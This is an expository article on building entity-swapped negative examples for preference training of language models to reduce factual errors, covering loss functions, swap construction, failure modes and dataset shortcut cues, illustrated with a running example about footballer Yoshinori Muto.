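# Training Language Models on Entity-Swapped Negative Examples to Reduce Factual Errors

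## Factual errors, negative examples and the training methods that use them

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. One way to reduce these errors is to train models on pairs made up of a correct text and a copy with a wrong name, place, date or number. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) builds one such pair from a news article about the Japanese footballer Yoshinori Muto. In the correct sentence, Muto has just finished an economics degree at Keio University and is about to join Chelsea. The altered sentence differs only in replacing Keio University with Vitesse Arnhem, a Dutch football club that the article mentions because Muto may go there on loan.

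A text's entities are the specific things it names, such as people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Replacing an entity in a correct sentence with a wrong one produces an entity-swapped negative. "Negative" means only that the model should learn not to write the sentence. A preference pair combines a prompt with two responses, the correct sentence (chosen) and the altered one (rejected). A hard negative is a wrong example that a reader could easily mistake for the right one.

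### What counts as a factual error

The Vitesse Arnhem sentence is false, which is a failure of factuality, and it contradicts the article, which is a failure of faithfulness. The two failures usually occur together, but if the journalist had got the university wrong, a summary repeating the mistake would be faithful and false. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), makes the same distinction between "factual consistency" with the source and "factual correctness" about the world.

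Li and colleagues also separate errors that contradict a source from errors that add to it. In their running example, an article reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. A summary that says this of an Ebola vaccine contradicts the article using another name from it, much as the Muto swap does. A summary that says China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds something the article doesn't mention. Additions are hard to score because a strict test of faithfulness counts them all as errors, even though many are true. In work that the survey cites, more than half of the entities that summarisation models had added were factually correct.

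The common word for all of these errors is hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses it for false statements, logical contradictions and baseless fabrications, which is too broad to help much in designing training data. It matters a good deal whether the prompt contains the source. If the prompt includes the Muto article, a model can find the university by reading. Otherwise it has to recall the university from its training, and a pair that teaches careful reading may do little for recall.

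### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The obvious way to make a model more accurate is to train it on accurate text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the correct response and $|y|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$ is $\pi_\theta$.

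Just after "degree at", the loss depends only on the probability of "Keio". The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "Keio" must lower the total probability of the others. The decrease could come from "Vitesse", but it could just as well come from thousands of irrelevant words while the probability of "Vitesse" stays the same.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained OPT-350M, a small model, on only the preferred responses from a collection of dialogues. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The preferences in that collection concern helpfulness and harm more than facts, so the result shows that the loss allows such increases, but not how often they occur with names and dates.

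In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) used a task closer to factual knowledge. They trained Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers, which raised accuracy on the held-out multiple-choice test from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more probable, but the probability of the most likely wrong answer hardly fell. They then trained a second set of weights on wrong answers to the same questions, and scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first set minus its log-likelihood under the second. This raised accuracy to 81%. Much of the gain came very early, with the increase from 64 to 128 wrong answers adding nearly 15 points.

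Plausible wrong answers, taken from the options of the same question, worked best, though even text from an unrelated benchmark brought accuracy to about 70%. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already held the knowledge, and that the wrong answers helped to separate it from plausible alternatives. That seems reasonable, since a few hundred wrong answers can hardly teach much science. But the second set of weights may also have picked up how test-writers phrase their wrong options. The two-part model also cannot easily generate text, so the experiment tested how well it ranks answers and gives only indirect evidence about how well it would write them.

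Correct text can also do harm. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues that a correct example teaches a model how to answer but also requires it to state facts it may not have learned, which encourages plausible guesses in other answers.

SFT can still use wrong text indirectly. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists options that include having a stronger model rewrite wrong answers into right ones and marking wrong examples with a prefix during training. Both methods leave the loss unchanged, so training still raises the probability of whatever text the model is trained on.

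### Losses that take both responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, compares the two responses directly. For any response $y$, let $s(y)$ be the shift in its log-probability since training began:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The margin between the two responses is the difference of their shifts, multiplied by a constant:

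$$m = \beta \, [\, s(y_w) - s(y_l) \,]$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. A response that training has made more probable has a positive shift, and one that it has made less probable a negative shift. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. The loss is then

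$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma(m) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ squeezes the margin into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the Keio sentence while halving that of the Vitesse sentence. The margin becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The margin and loss would be the same if the Keio sentence had *fallen* to half its old probability and the Vitesse sentence to an eighth. This second case is an instance of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while its margin over the rejected response grows.

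Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

Under this loss, the margin $m$ for a swapped pair depends only on the tokens from the swap onward. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and both responses have the same tokens in the same context before the swap, so those terms cancel. For the Muto pair, everything through "degree at" cancels, leaving the name and the later words, which are identical in both sentences but follow different names. Two freely written answers would usually also differ in length, tone and choice of content, and all of these differences would affect the margin. The main advantage of editing is that the error is nearly the only difference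 between the two responses.

ORPO (Hong et al.) drops the reference model and minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the chosen response and $\lambda$ weights the preference term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$. The odds of a response are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

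### Whose mistakes are they?

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO with both responses sampled from the reference model, but later practice has not always followed this. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by origin, and in one large class the two responses come from different people or different models.

A negative is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy otherwise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs in nearly the same way, but also allows a recent checkpoint of the model as the source. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives a typical recipe, which samples two answers to each prompt from the current model and uses a separate ranking model to pick the better one. The ranking model ranks answers by overall preference, so the rejected answer need not contain a factual error.

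An entity-swapped negative is off-policy, since a program, a person or another model made the edit. But *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. By that definition, a well-made swap could be on-policy if the model might plausibly have written it unaided. A swap that gives someone a degree from Vitesse Arnhem, a football club, may be too improbable to qualify.

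### How researchers count errors

Exact match, the simplest measure, checks whether the output is identical to the reference answer. It is easy to compute and requires no judgment, but it penalizes harmless differences. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) use it as their main score in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, a study of code completion, but call it brittle because a model that writes the right line and then keeps going scores zero. When they cut each output to the length of the reference, the score of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.8% to 48.8%, so those six points reflected a failure to stop in the right place rather than factual errors in the code.

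Longer text needs a finer measure. Claim-by-claim checking splits a response into small statements and tests each against a source or reference material. The Muto sentence makes roughly four claims: he finished a degree recently, it was in economics, it was at Keio, and he is to join Chelsea. The swapped version gets three of the four right. The resulting score shows how much of a text is wrong, but a model can improve it by saying less. Chen and colleagues use exact match for short answers and two automatic checkers for longer text, AlignScore for summaries and MiniCheck for long answers. Both checkers rate agreement with a source, so they measure faithfulness and would not detect errors in the source itself.

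Many studies instead use a language model as the judge, but the judge may accept the same plausible errors as the model under test. Erfanian and colleagues measure this weakness by showing three judge models a wrong completion without warning that it may be wrong. They call the share that accept it the fool rate. A high fool rate marks the completion as a hard negative, and as one that these judges could not have graded reliably.

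Multiple-choice evaluation needs no judge. Hamdan and Yuret compare the likelihoods that the model assigns to a fixed set of options, without having it generate text. The score covers only those options, so a model may rank Keio above Vitesse Arnhem and still name a third institution when it writes freely.

### Three views of what helps

Researchers disagree about which part of these methods reduces errors. Some hold that edited negatives work because the editor decides exactly what is wrong and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Chen and colleagues, who hold this view, tested conflicts between a source text and a model's stored knowledge. They found that DPO on edited pairs made a small model follow the source more closely than SFT on the same data did.

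Others think only the model's own mistakes are worth training on. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that, for models that describe images, results depend largely on whether the pairs are on-policy relative to the reference model. It reasons that, because DPO keeps the trained model near the reference, the trained model learns little from text the reference would hardly ever produce.

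The most skeptical view is that most of the improvement comes from training on the correct answers. The best support for this comes from Erfanian and colleagues, who created wrong code completions by, for instance, replacing a real method name with an invented one. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. Exact match on their main test started at 42.9%. It rose to 61.7% with SFT on the correct completions alone and to 62.4% with ORPO on both correct and wrong completions, but fell to 24.2% with DPO on both. Adding the wrong completions therefore improved exact match by at most 0.7 percentage points over SFT. Prose may well behave differently, because in this code task a single reference line determines what is correct.

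Four narrower disagreements underlie these positions, and the Muto pair illustrates the first two. The first is whether the negative examples are realistic. A model that misremembers where Muto studied would more likely name another Japanese university than a football club, so the swap may train against an error that hardly ever occurs. The second is about shortcut cues, surface features that separate right from wrong without any knowledge of the fact. A model could score perfectly on pairs like this one by learning only that degrees come from universities, without knowing anything about Muto.

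The training loss is a separate issue. Even a realistic negative, with no cue that gives it away, might be better used to select good training examples than as text that the loss trains the model to make less likely. The gap between ORPO and DPO in the code experiment also suggests that the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of negatives.

A model trained on swapped names will probably get better at spotting swapped names, which will raise its accuracy on a test made by the same procedure. An out-of-domain test checks whether the training transfers to topics, tasks or kinds of error absent from the training data, and is much harder to pass just by spotting swapped names. If a model trained on pairs from football news also makes fewer mistakes about medicine, or stops inventing citations, it has learned something more general than how to spot the swaps it was trained on.

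## How the wrong entity is chosen and put in place

A program makes an entity-swapped negative by finding the entities in a correct text, choosing one and finding a candidate to replace it. It then inserts the candidate, repairs the sentence around it and checks that the result is false. Finding the candidate and checking the result are the hardest steps, because a good replacement must be similar enough to the original to seem plausible but still make the text false.

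### Picking the text and the entity

Correct text is surprisingly hard to find. Much of the early work used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; not the *SFAD* team) cites annotations of 500 of its reference summaries. Only 23.1% were faithful to the article, while 73.1% added something it didn't contain. Swapping a name in a summary that is already wrong gives a pair in which both summaries are wrong, so the 2021 team used only summaries whose entities all appear in the article. This filter takes little compute, but it would pass a summary that puts the right names in the wrong roles.

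Named-entity recognition software then labels each name, date and number by type, such as person, organisation or date. Most methods require the replacement to have the same label as the original, which rules out swapping a person for a place. But the labels are broad. Keio University and Vitesse Arnhem would both count as organisations, so the label alone wouldn't have prevented that swap.

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) takes the simplest approach and makes a separate negative for each entity in the summary. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that rules about names can't cover every fact, so their method, *CO2Sum*, uses a language model to pick the words instead. It deletes short runs of words from a summary sentence in up to three rounds. It keeps the shortened versions that the language model rates most probable, then picks the one that best predicts what comes next in the article. The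 remaining words should be the ones that express the fact, and the program replaces them.

To test whether the choice of words matters, Liu and colleagues trained BART, a common summarising model, on negatives made in several ways from CNN and Daily Mail stories. They scored the summaries with QAGS, which checks whether questions about a summary have the same answers in the summary and the article. BART scored 70.15 without negatives, 70.72 with random words replaced, 72.17 with named entities replaced and 72.82 with the words their own method picked, so plain entity swaps achieved most of the gain. On QuestEval, a related measure, BART scored 30.68 without negatives. None of these negatives improved on that, and only a further variant of the new method did, at 30.79. These results are therefore only weak evidence that a more sophisticated choice of words helps.

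### Where the replacement comes from

The replacement entity can come from the article itself. Chen and colleagues replace a name in the summary with another name from the article that has the same entity label, and Cao and Wang do the same in a method they call SwapEnt. In a reference summary about a rare owl found starving in Flintshire, SwapEnt changes "Flintshire" to "Bettisfield", another place in the article. The new name is on topic, and the error resembles those that summarisers make. Cao and Wang had annotators mark errors in 600 summaries by two models of the time. Over 55% of the errors that misrepresented content from the article involved a named entity.

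But an article doesn't always contain a sensible alternative. Chen and colleagues also used swaps to correct summaries. Their program generated versions of a summary by replacing its entities with others from the article, and a classifier trained on correct and swapped summaries picked the best version. One correction changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87 to 39, because his true age wasn't in the article and 39 was a number with the same label.

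Human raters judged 95 of the changed summaries. After the changes, the share that were faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but the share that misused the article's own material also rose, from 1.7% to 29.1%. Even a classifier trained on same-document swaps often chose the wrong entity, which suggests that these swaps can be hard negatives, although in some cases the article did not contain the right one.

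Swaps within an article cannot imitate errors in which a model adds material from outside it, and these errors were more common. Of BART's summaries of XSum articles, 58.7% contained at least one addition that the annotators could not verify. To produce such errors, Cao and Wang blank out a name and have BART fill the gap without seeing the article, a method they call MaskEnt. They take three guesses per gap and keep those that contain a name found in neither the article nor the reference. Their main worry is that the guesses drift off topic, so that a summariser can reject them without checking any detail.

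Cao and Wang make negatives by swapping entities, filling gaps, regenerating the rest of the sentence, or collecting a model's own doubtful summaries. Two of these methods also have versions that target a relation between phrases instead of a single name. The table shows what each method did to the owl summary.

| Method | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SwapEnt | One name, taken from the article | "Bettisfield" |
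| MaskEnt | One name, guessed without the article | "a field in South Yorkshire" |
| MaskRel | Two linked phrases, guessed without the article | "dead" in "London" |
| RegenEnt | Everything from the name onward | "Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre to recover" |
| RegenRel | Everything from the linked phrase onward | "in the grounds of a former coal mine", then a new ending |
| SysLowCon | The whole summary, written by a model | "An injured golden owl", found in Lancashire |

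For RegenEnt and RegenRel, a summarisation model takes the article as input and generates everything after the chosen point. This keeps the error closer to the article's subject, but the two summaries then differ in wording as well as in fact, so the change is much less precise than an edit.

SysLowCon collects the unedited summaries that a fine-tuned model writes for the training articles, and keeps those in which the first token of a name or number had a low probability. In one summary, BART mentioned "Manchester City" in error and gave the name's first token a probability of only 0.10. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne" in a correct mention of Wayne Rooney, although the first name wasn't in the article. These negatives are on-policy or close to it, since a version of the same model wrote them. Cao and Wang report that all of these kinds of negative made summaries more factual.

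CO2Sum also takes replacements from the article, but it chooses them by similarity instead of by label. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and picks at random among the article's words closest to the original. In one summary, this replaced "letter" with "request". Synonyms also have similar embeddings, so a replacement can leave the sentence true. If the letter asked for something, for example, "request" may be accurate. The published procedure doesn't check that the new sentence is false.

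A knowledge base, which stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, lets a replacement match the original entity more closely than a label does. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, take facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and replace each object with one that is true of another subject in the same relation. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps", because someone else served in the Marines. They built the data to train probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, so their work doesn't show whether such pairs improve what a model writes.

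An error can be implausible even when the relation is right. In another of their pairs, Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson, better known as Katy Perry, is married to Mitzi Green, an actress who died before Perry was born.

A strong language model can take such things into account if the prompt asks for a plausible mistake. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, compared the two approaches on a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A random draw from the other people in the dataset produced Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. GPT-5 produced Jens Lehmann, another well-known goalkeeper.

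Lee and colleagues used these swaps to test models that grade answers, not as training data, but their results suggest which swaps make easier negatives. They gave the grader a swapped reference answer and told it to grade against that. On one set of questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell by 37.3 points with random swaps and by 13.0 with plausible ones. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the swapped reference, more so when the reference was a random name. Random names therefore seem to clash more with what a model has already learned, which makes them easier negatives. The newer GPT-5 lost only 2.8 and 1.2 points, probably because it is better at following the instruction.

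When a strong model is asked to write a false statement, its typical failure is to write one that isn't clearly false. *DSCC-HS* (2025), which proposes a method for suppressing hallucinations, includes prompts that ask for plausible falsehoods. One of its examples changes Steve Jobs's birthplace from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which is a clean swap. Another takes the statement that people typically cut paper with scissors and replaces the scissors with a knife, "as it provides a cleaner edge". But many people do cut paper with a knife. The false answer also gives a reason, which the true one doesn't.

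### Changing the answer or changing the document

In most of these examples, the program changes the answer and uses the false version as the negative. A program can instead change the document that the model reads. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) takes a passage that gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as Chicago, replaces Chicago with Amritsar, an Indian city, and asks which city Soul comes from. Because the task is to follow the passage, Amritsar is now the correct answer and Chicago is wrong, even though Chicago is his real birthplace and the model may have learned it in training.

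In a preference pair, the prompt would contain the altered passage and the question, with Amritsar as the chosen answer and Chicago as the rejected one. Training on such pairs rewards faithfulness to the passage over factuality, which is reasonable when the passage is more up to date than the model and harmful when the passage is wrong. If the swap is made in the answer instead and the article is left unaltered, the chosen response is both faithful and true. Because of this difference, results for one design can't be applied to the other, although both are called entity substitution.

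Ju and colleagues built 99,094 entity-swapped examples from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of questions with passages that answer them. They drew replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers, accepting only those with the same label as the original and between 0.3 and 3 times its length. The run took about five and a half hours on one ordinary machine, so making examples at scale is not difficult. Low coverage is a bigger problem, since only 56.7% of the questions yielded an example. The most common reason for failure was that the answer wasn't a named entity. Ju and colleagues report no training results, so whether these examples make a model more faithful remains open.

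### Repeated mentions and broken context

If a program changes only one mention of a name that occurs several times in a document, the others reveal the original, so Ju and colleagues replace every occurrence. In their David Soul passage, replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" also turned the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team, into the "Amritsar White Sox". The program left the state unchanged, so the passage says Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". It also doesn't identify pronouns and abbreviations that refer to the old name, so if a woman's name replaces a man's, "he" stays in the text.

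Simple checks don't catch any of these errors. All 200 examples in a sample passed four tests: the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was within bounds. "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all four. The sample also came only from SQuAD, whereas the Soul passage is from TriviaQA. Ju and colleagues print another TriviaQA example in which Sri Lanka is supposed to replace the Maldives, but the altered passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. The mistake may be in the paper and not in the data, but an audit of SQuAD passages couldn't show which.

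Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, repairs swapped text much more carefully for a benchmark that tests whether models notice misleading passages. The program replaces every mention, removes shortened forms of the old name and corrects "a" to "an". It rejects a replacement that has more than three times as many words as the original, or that turns an ordinary name into a bare acronym. It shifts years by 10, 20 or 30 and changes other whole numbers by roughly 10 to 30%. It discards any passage that still contains the right answer. Because these rules are strict, only 202 of 500 questions from one dataset and 330 of 500 from another produced an acceptable swap.

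Setiawan then read 200 of the altered passages and judged 59% fluent, 28% borderline and 13% broken. One borderline passage has a programme airing on "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)", because the swap replaced the National Broadcasting Company's name but left its abbreviation. In another, Linda Warren overtakes a coaching record and the next sentence still begins "Shula retired". In a broken passage, the Samuel Adams Brewery replaces the Dutch Empire as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. Organisation swaps were broken most often, at 41%, compared with 9 to 10% for people and locations. That fits the range of things the organisation label covers. Some date shifts failed by putting a conviction before the crime.

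The "fluent" standard is low enough to include a passage in which Jaime Jarrín, an American baseball broadcaster, takes office as the 14th President of India. The passage reads well, but a model with any knowledge of India would be unlikely to produce it.

Setiawan measured how often small models answered from a misleading passage when they should have declined. Removing the broken swaps raised the average only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%. But Setiawan didn't train these models. Over thousands of training pairs, a model has many chances to learn that odd contexts go with wrong answers, and even a small share of broken examples could teach it that.

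### Swaps that turn out to be true

A swap can also fail because the new sentence is true. The replacement may be another name for the same thing, the question may have several right answers, or one place may contain the other. For example, Bettisfield lies in a detached part of the historic county of Flintshire, so an owl found in Bettisfield may well have been found in Flintshire too. SwapEnt's example of an error could therefore be a more precise version of the truth. Training on such a pair would teach the model to avoid a correct statement.

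Knowledge bases make the problem easier to state. Let $(s, r, o)$ be a true fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, and let $O_r(s)$ be the set of all objects for which the relation holds. Replacing $o$ with $o'$ gives a false statement only if

$$o' \notin O_r(s)$$

To check that a replacement entity is wrong, the program needs a complete list of right answers, which knowledge bases seldom have. If each subject has exactly one object, as with place of birth, that list is just $\{o\}$, and any other object at the same level of detail is wrong. But a person may have worked in a dozen cities, and if the database lists only one of them, the program will label true statements about the others as false.

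Wu and Wei therefore chose 38 relations that they describe as near one-to-one. They dropped one because they could place a false object for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects, and used one sentence template for each of the remaining 37. In a strictly one-to-one relation, no two subjects would share an object, but the swap doesn't need that. Many people served in the United States Army, for example, and the Darnell pair still works as long as he didn't also serve in the Marines. Because the labels come from a table, no model has to write or judge any of the 1,151,844 statements.

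The 37 relations include places of birth and death, which have one value per subject, but also citizenship, languages spoken, places of work and marriage, which can have several. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's two languages, swapping in the other produces a true statement labeled false. Outdated facts cause the opposite error, a false statement labeled true. In the Katy Perry pair, the version labeled correct says that she is married to Russell Brand, but they divorced in 2012. Statements like this need a date, even if the relation has only one value per subject at a time.

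Where no table exists, other models can check the swaps. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if none of thirteen models accepted it as the right answer, and people then reviewed the results. This removes many swaps that happen to be true, but not all. In one remaining item, Iceland is made up of a series of "volcanoes" in the right answer and "glaciers" in the wrong one, although glaciers cover about a tenth of the country.

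The check also has a drawback for anyone who wants hard negatives. Discarding everything a model accepts removes the most convincing errors along with the swaps that happen to be true. Erfanian and colleagues use their fool rate to look for those convincing errors. Separating them from the true statements requires a reliable outside source or a person.

An invented name is very unlikely to be the right answer by accident, because it belongs to nobody. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark on how stored knowledge affects reading, replaces real entities with fictional ones. Its instructions require the model that invents the names to check that no real entity bears them, match the kind of organisation, and avoid contradicting cues in the document. They also forbid ordinary surnames and slight changes to famous names. Invented names would make weak negatives, though, since a model could learn to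 reject unfamiliar names without learning any facts.

### One pair from start to finish

The Muto article shows how the steps fit together. *HPSS* (2025), a paper on prompts for models that grade text, reprints parts of it. A correct text based on those parts might read:

> Muto graduated from Keio University in Tokyo two weeks ago with an economics degree. Chelsea hope to sign the Keio graduate this summer.

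The recogniser would mark Muto, Keio University, Tokyo and Chelsea, along with the time expressions. Keio University is a good choice for the swap because the article states the fact outright and a degree normally comes from one university. The other organisations in the article are football clubs, so none of them is a suitable replacement. Suppose a strong model is asked for institutions that someone might confuse with Keio, and it suggests Kyoto University, Keio Gijuku and Waseda University.

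Kyoto University does not work as the replacement because the words after it would place it in Tokyo, so a reader could reject the sentence without knowing anything about Muto. Changing Tokyo to Kyoto as well would fix this but add a second difference to the pair.

Keio Gijuku fails as a wrong entity because it is the Japanese name of the same university, so the sentence stays true. A program that compares the two strings would find them different, and a rule against shortened forms would also let it through, since neither name is a shorter version of the other. Only a list of aliases, or someone who knows the name, would catch it.

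Waseda University passes. It is a private university in Tokyo, so the context still fits, and it is the kind of mistake that a person or a model might make. The program has to change both mentions:

> Muto graduated from Waseda University in Tokyo two weeks ago with an economics degree. Chelsea hope to sign the Waseda graduate this summer.

A search shows that "Keio" no longer appears, and a check against the article shows that the new claim is false. The pair is better suited to a prompt containing only the question of where Muto studied. If the prompt also included the article, a model could reject Waseda simply because the name isn't in it.

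## Cues that give the wrong version away, and how to remove them

The Waseda sentence is a good negative on its own because it is false, fluent and plausible. But training on thousands of such pairs could still teach a model nothing about where people studied. If "Waseda" appears only in rejected sentences, the model can use that word alone to identify the false sentence.

### How a cue lowers the loss

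Suppose DPO changes a model in only one way, by shifting the log-probability of every response by $w f(y)$. Here $f(y)$ is 1 if the response contains some cue and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is a number that training adjusts. (The shift also needs a constant to keep the probabilities summing to one, but the constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.) The margin for pair $i$ is then

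$$m_i = \beta\, w\, d_i, \qquad d_i = f(y_w) - f(y_l)$$

Training starts at $w = 0$, where the slope of the average loss with respect to $w$ is $-\beta \bar{d}/2$, with $\bar{d}$ the average of $d_i$ over all pairs. Training therefore changes $w$ whenever the cue is more common on one side, even if the cue is unrelated to truth.

If every wrong response contains the cue and no correct one does, each $d_i$ is $-1$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering $w$ to $-10$ raises every margin to 1 and cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.31 without teaching the model any facts. Learning that Muto went to Keio would lower the loss on only one pair.

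A model that learns to reject wrong responses by a cue will keep making errors that lack the cue. It can also look more accurate than it is. For example, if the wrong responses are usually longer, training favours short answers, which make fewer claims and so tend to contain fewer false ones. SFT on the correct responses alone avoids this problem because the loss doesn't include the wrong ones.

### Eight common cues

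The table gives an invented example of each cue. The correct sentence is always "Muto, a Keio University graduate, hopes to join Chelsea."

| Cue | How the wrong version begins |
|---|---|
| Telltale name | "Muto, a Fakeston University graduate" |
| Length | "Muto, a graduate of Waseda University, one of the best-known private universities in Japan" |
| Stock phrase | "As is well known, Muto, a Waseda University graduate" |
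| Wrong entity type | "Muto, a Vitesse Arnhem graduate" |
| Rare name | "Muto, a Takasaki City University of Economics graduate" |
| Awkward grammar | "Muto, a Osaka University graduate" |
| Editing model's style | "Muto, who proudly holds a degree from Waseda University" |
| Entity that occurs only on the wrong side | "Muto, a Waseda University graduate", when no correct sentence in the data mentions Waseda |

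A reader can spot an invented name like "Fakeston" or a wrong article like "a Osaka" in a single example. Other cues don't make any one sentence look odd, so only a count over the whole dataset would expose them.

When Erfanian and colleagues first asked strong models for wrong code completions, some of the invented identifiers (such as function and variable names) began with "Fake", "Bogus" or "Hallucinated". A model trained to reject these completions would learn to avoid those prefixes, which real coding errors rarely have. The team then told the generators to keep new names plausible.

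That instruction doesn't deal with subtler habits. One generator overused verbs in camel case, a style that joins words with capital letters, and another invented decorators (labels attached to functions) typical of particular software frameworks. Erfanian and colleagues used three generators to vary these habits. But every correct completion came from existing code on GitHub and every wrong one from a model, so any habit the three generators share would still identify the wrong completions.

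Stock phrases and length gave away the wrong answers in *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for detecting errors in answers that a model writes after using an external tool, such as a search engine or a database. In one class of error, the answer offers to do something that no available tool can do, such as making a booking. Ivanov and colleagues created these examples by prompting an editing model to append a one-sentence offer, and 99.0% of them ended with a sentence that began "Would you like...". A classifier could identify the error from those three words without checking which tools were available.

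Two other classes were recognisable from length alone. Answers that added unsupported material were longer than correct ones, and answers that left something out were shorter. These differences follow from the definitions of the errors, so better prompts would not have removed them.

### The blind test

A blind test looks for cues by hiding everything a model would need to judge the facts. A classifier trains on part of the data to separate correct responses from wrong ones, seeing only the responses and not the source or the question. It then labels the rest. Both versions of a pair must stay in the same part, so that the classifier can't use one to recognise the other. If it does better than guessing, the responses themselves contain information about which ones are correct.

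In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 14 existing benchmarks. Their classifier was a logistic regression with six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how often it repeats words. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

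The worst result was for HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with wrong ones written by a language model. The AUC was 0.973 and the accuracy 94.4%, mainly because the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length and word-repetition features, the AUC fell to 0.544. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same cue, with an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. MedHallu, which pairs medical conclusions with model-written errors, had an AUC of 0.821, only partly because of length. Some benchmarks had almost no such cues. For example, PIQA, a test of practical common sense, had an AUC of 0.509.

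On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the classifier chose correctly 68.9% of the time without seeing a question. Negation was the main cue. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and 0 wrong ones, and "no" appeared in 195 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. Still, a model that learns to prefer denials as a shortcut will do badly on questions where the answer is yes.

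The classifier that uses six counts of words and letters can't store facts, so its success must come from the form of the answers. A high score is harder to interpret when the classifier is a language model. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83% on the revised TruthfulQA after training on the answers without the questions. That model may have found subtler cues than negation, or it may have already known facts such as that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs.

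The same ambiguity affects any blind test on famous facts, because a classifier that reads "Einstein was born in Ulm" and "Einstein was born in Munich" can pick the first from memory. Memory can't help with an invented person whose birthplace was chosen at random, so accuracy reliably above chance on such examples proves that a shortcut exists.

A small example shows how to separate the two causes. Suppose the classifier picks the correct version whenever it either knows the fact or has learned a cue in the pair, and otherwise guesses. Let $k$ be the share of facts it knows and $c$ the share of pairs with a cue. If the two are independent, its accuracy is

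$$a = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)(1-c)$$

A classifier that guesses when unsure could score 70% on pairs about famous people either by knowing 40% of the facts with no cues to use, or by finding a cue in 40% of the pairs while knowing none of the facts.

Suppose the same program makes 1,000 pairs about invented people, and the classifier gets 600 right. Guessing would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so luck can't explain the result. The classifier can't know facts about invented people, so $k$ is zero and $c$ must be 0.2. If cues are equally common in the pairs about famous people, the classifier must have known a quarter of those facts to score 70%.

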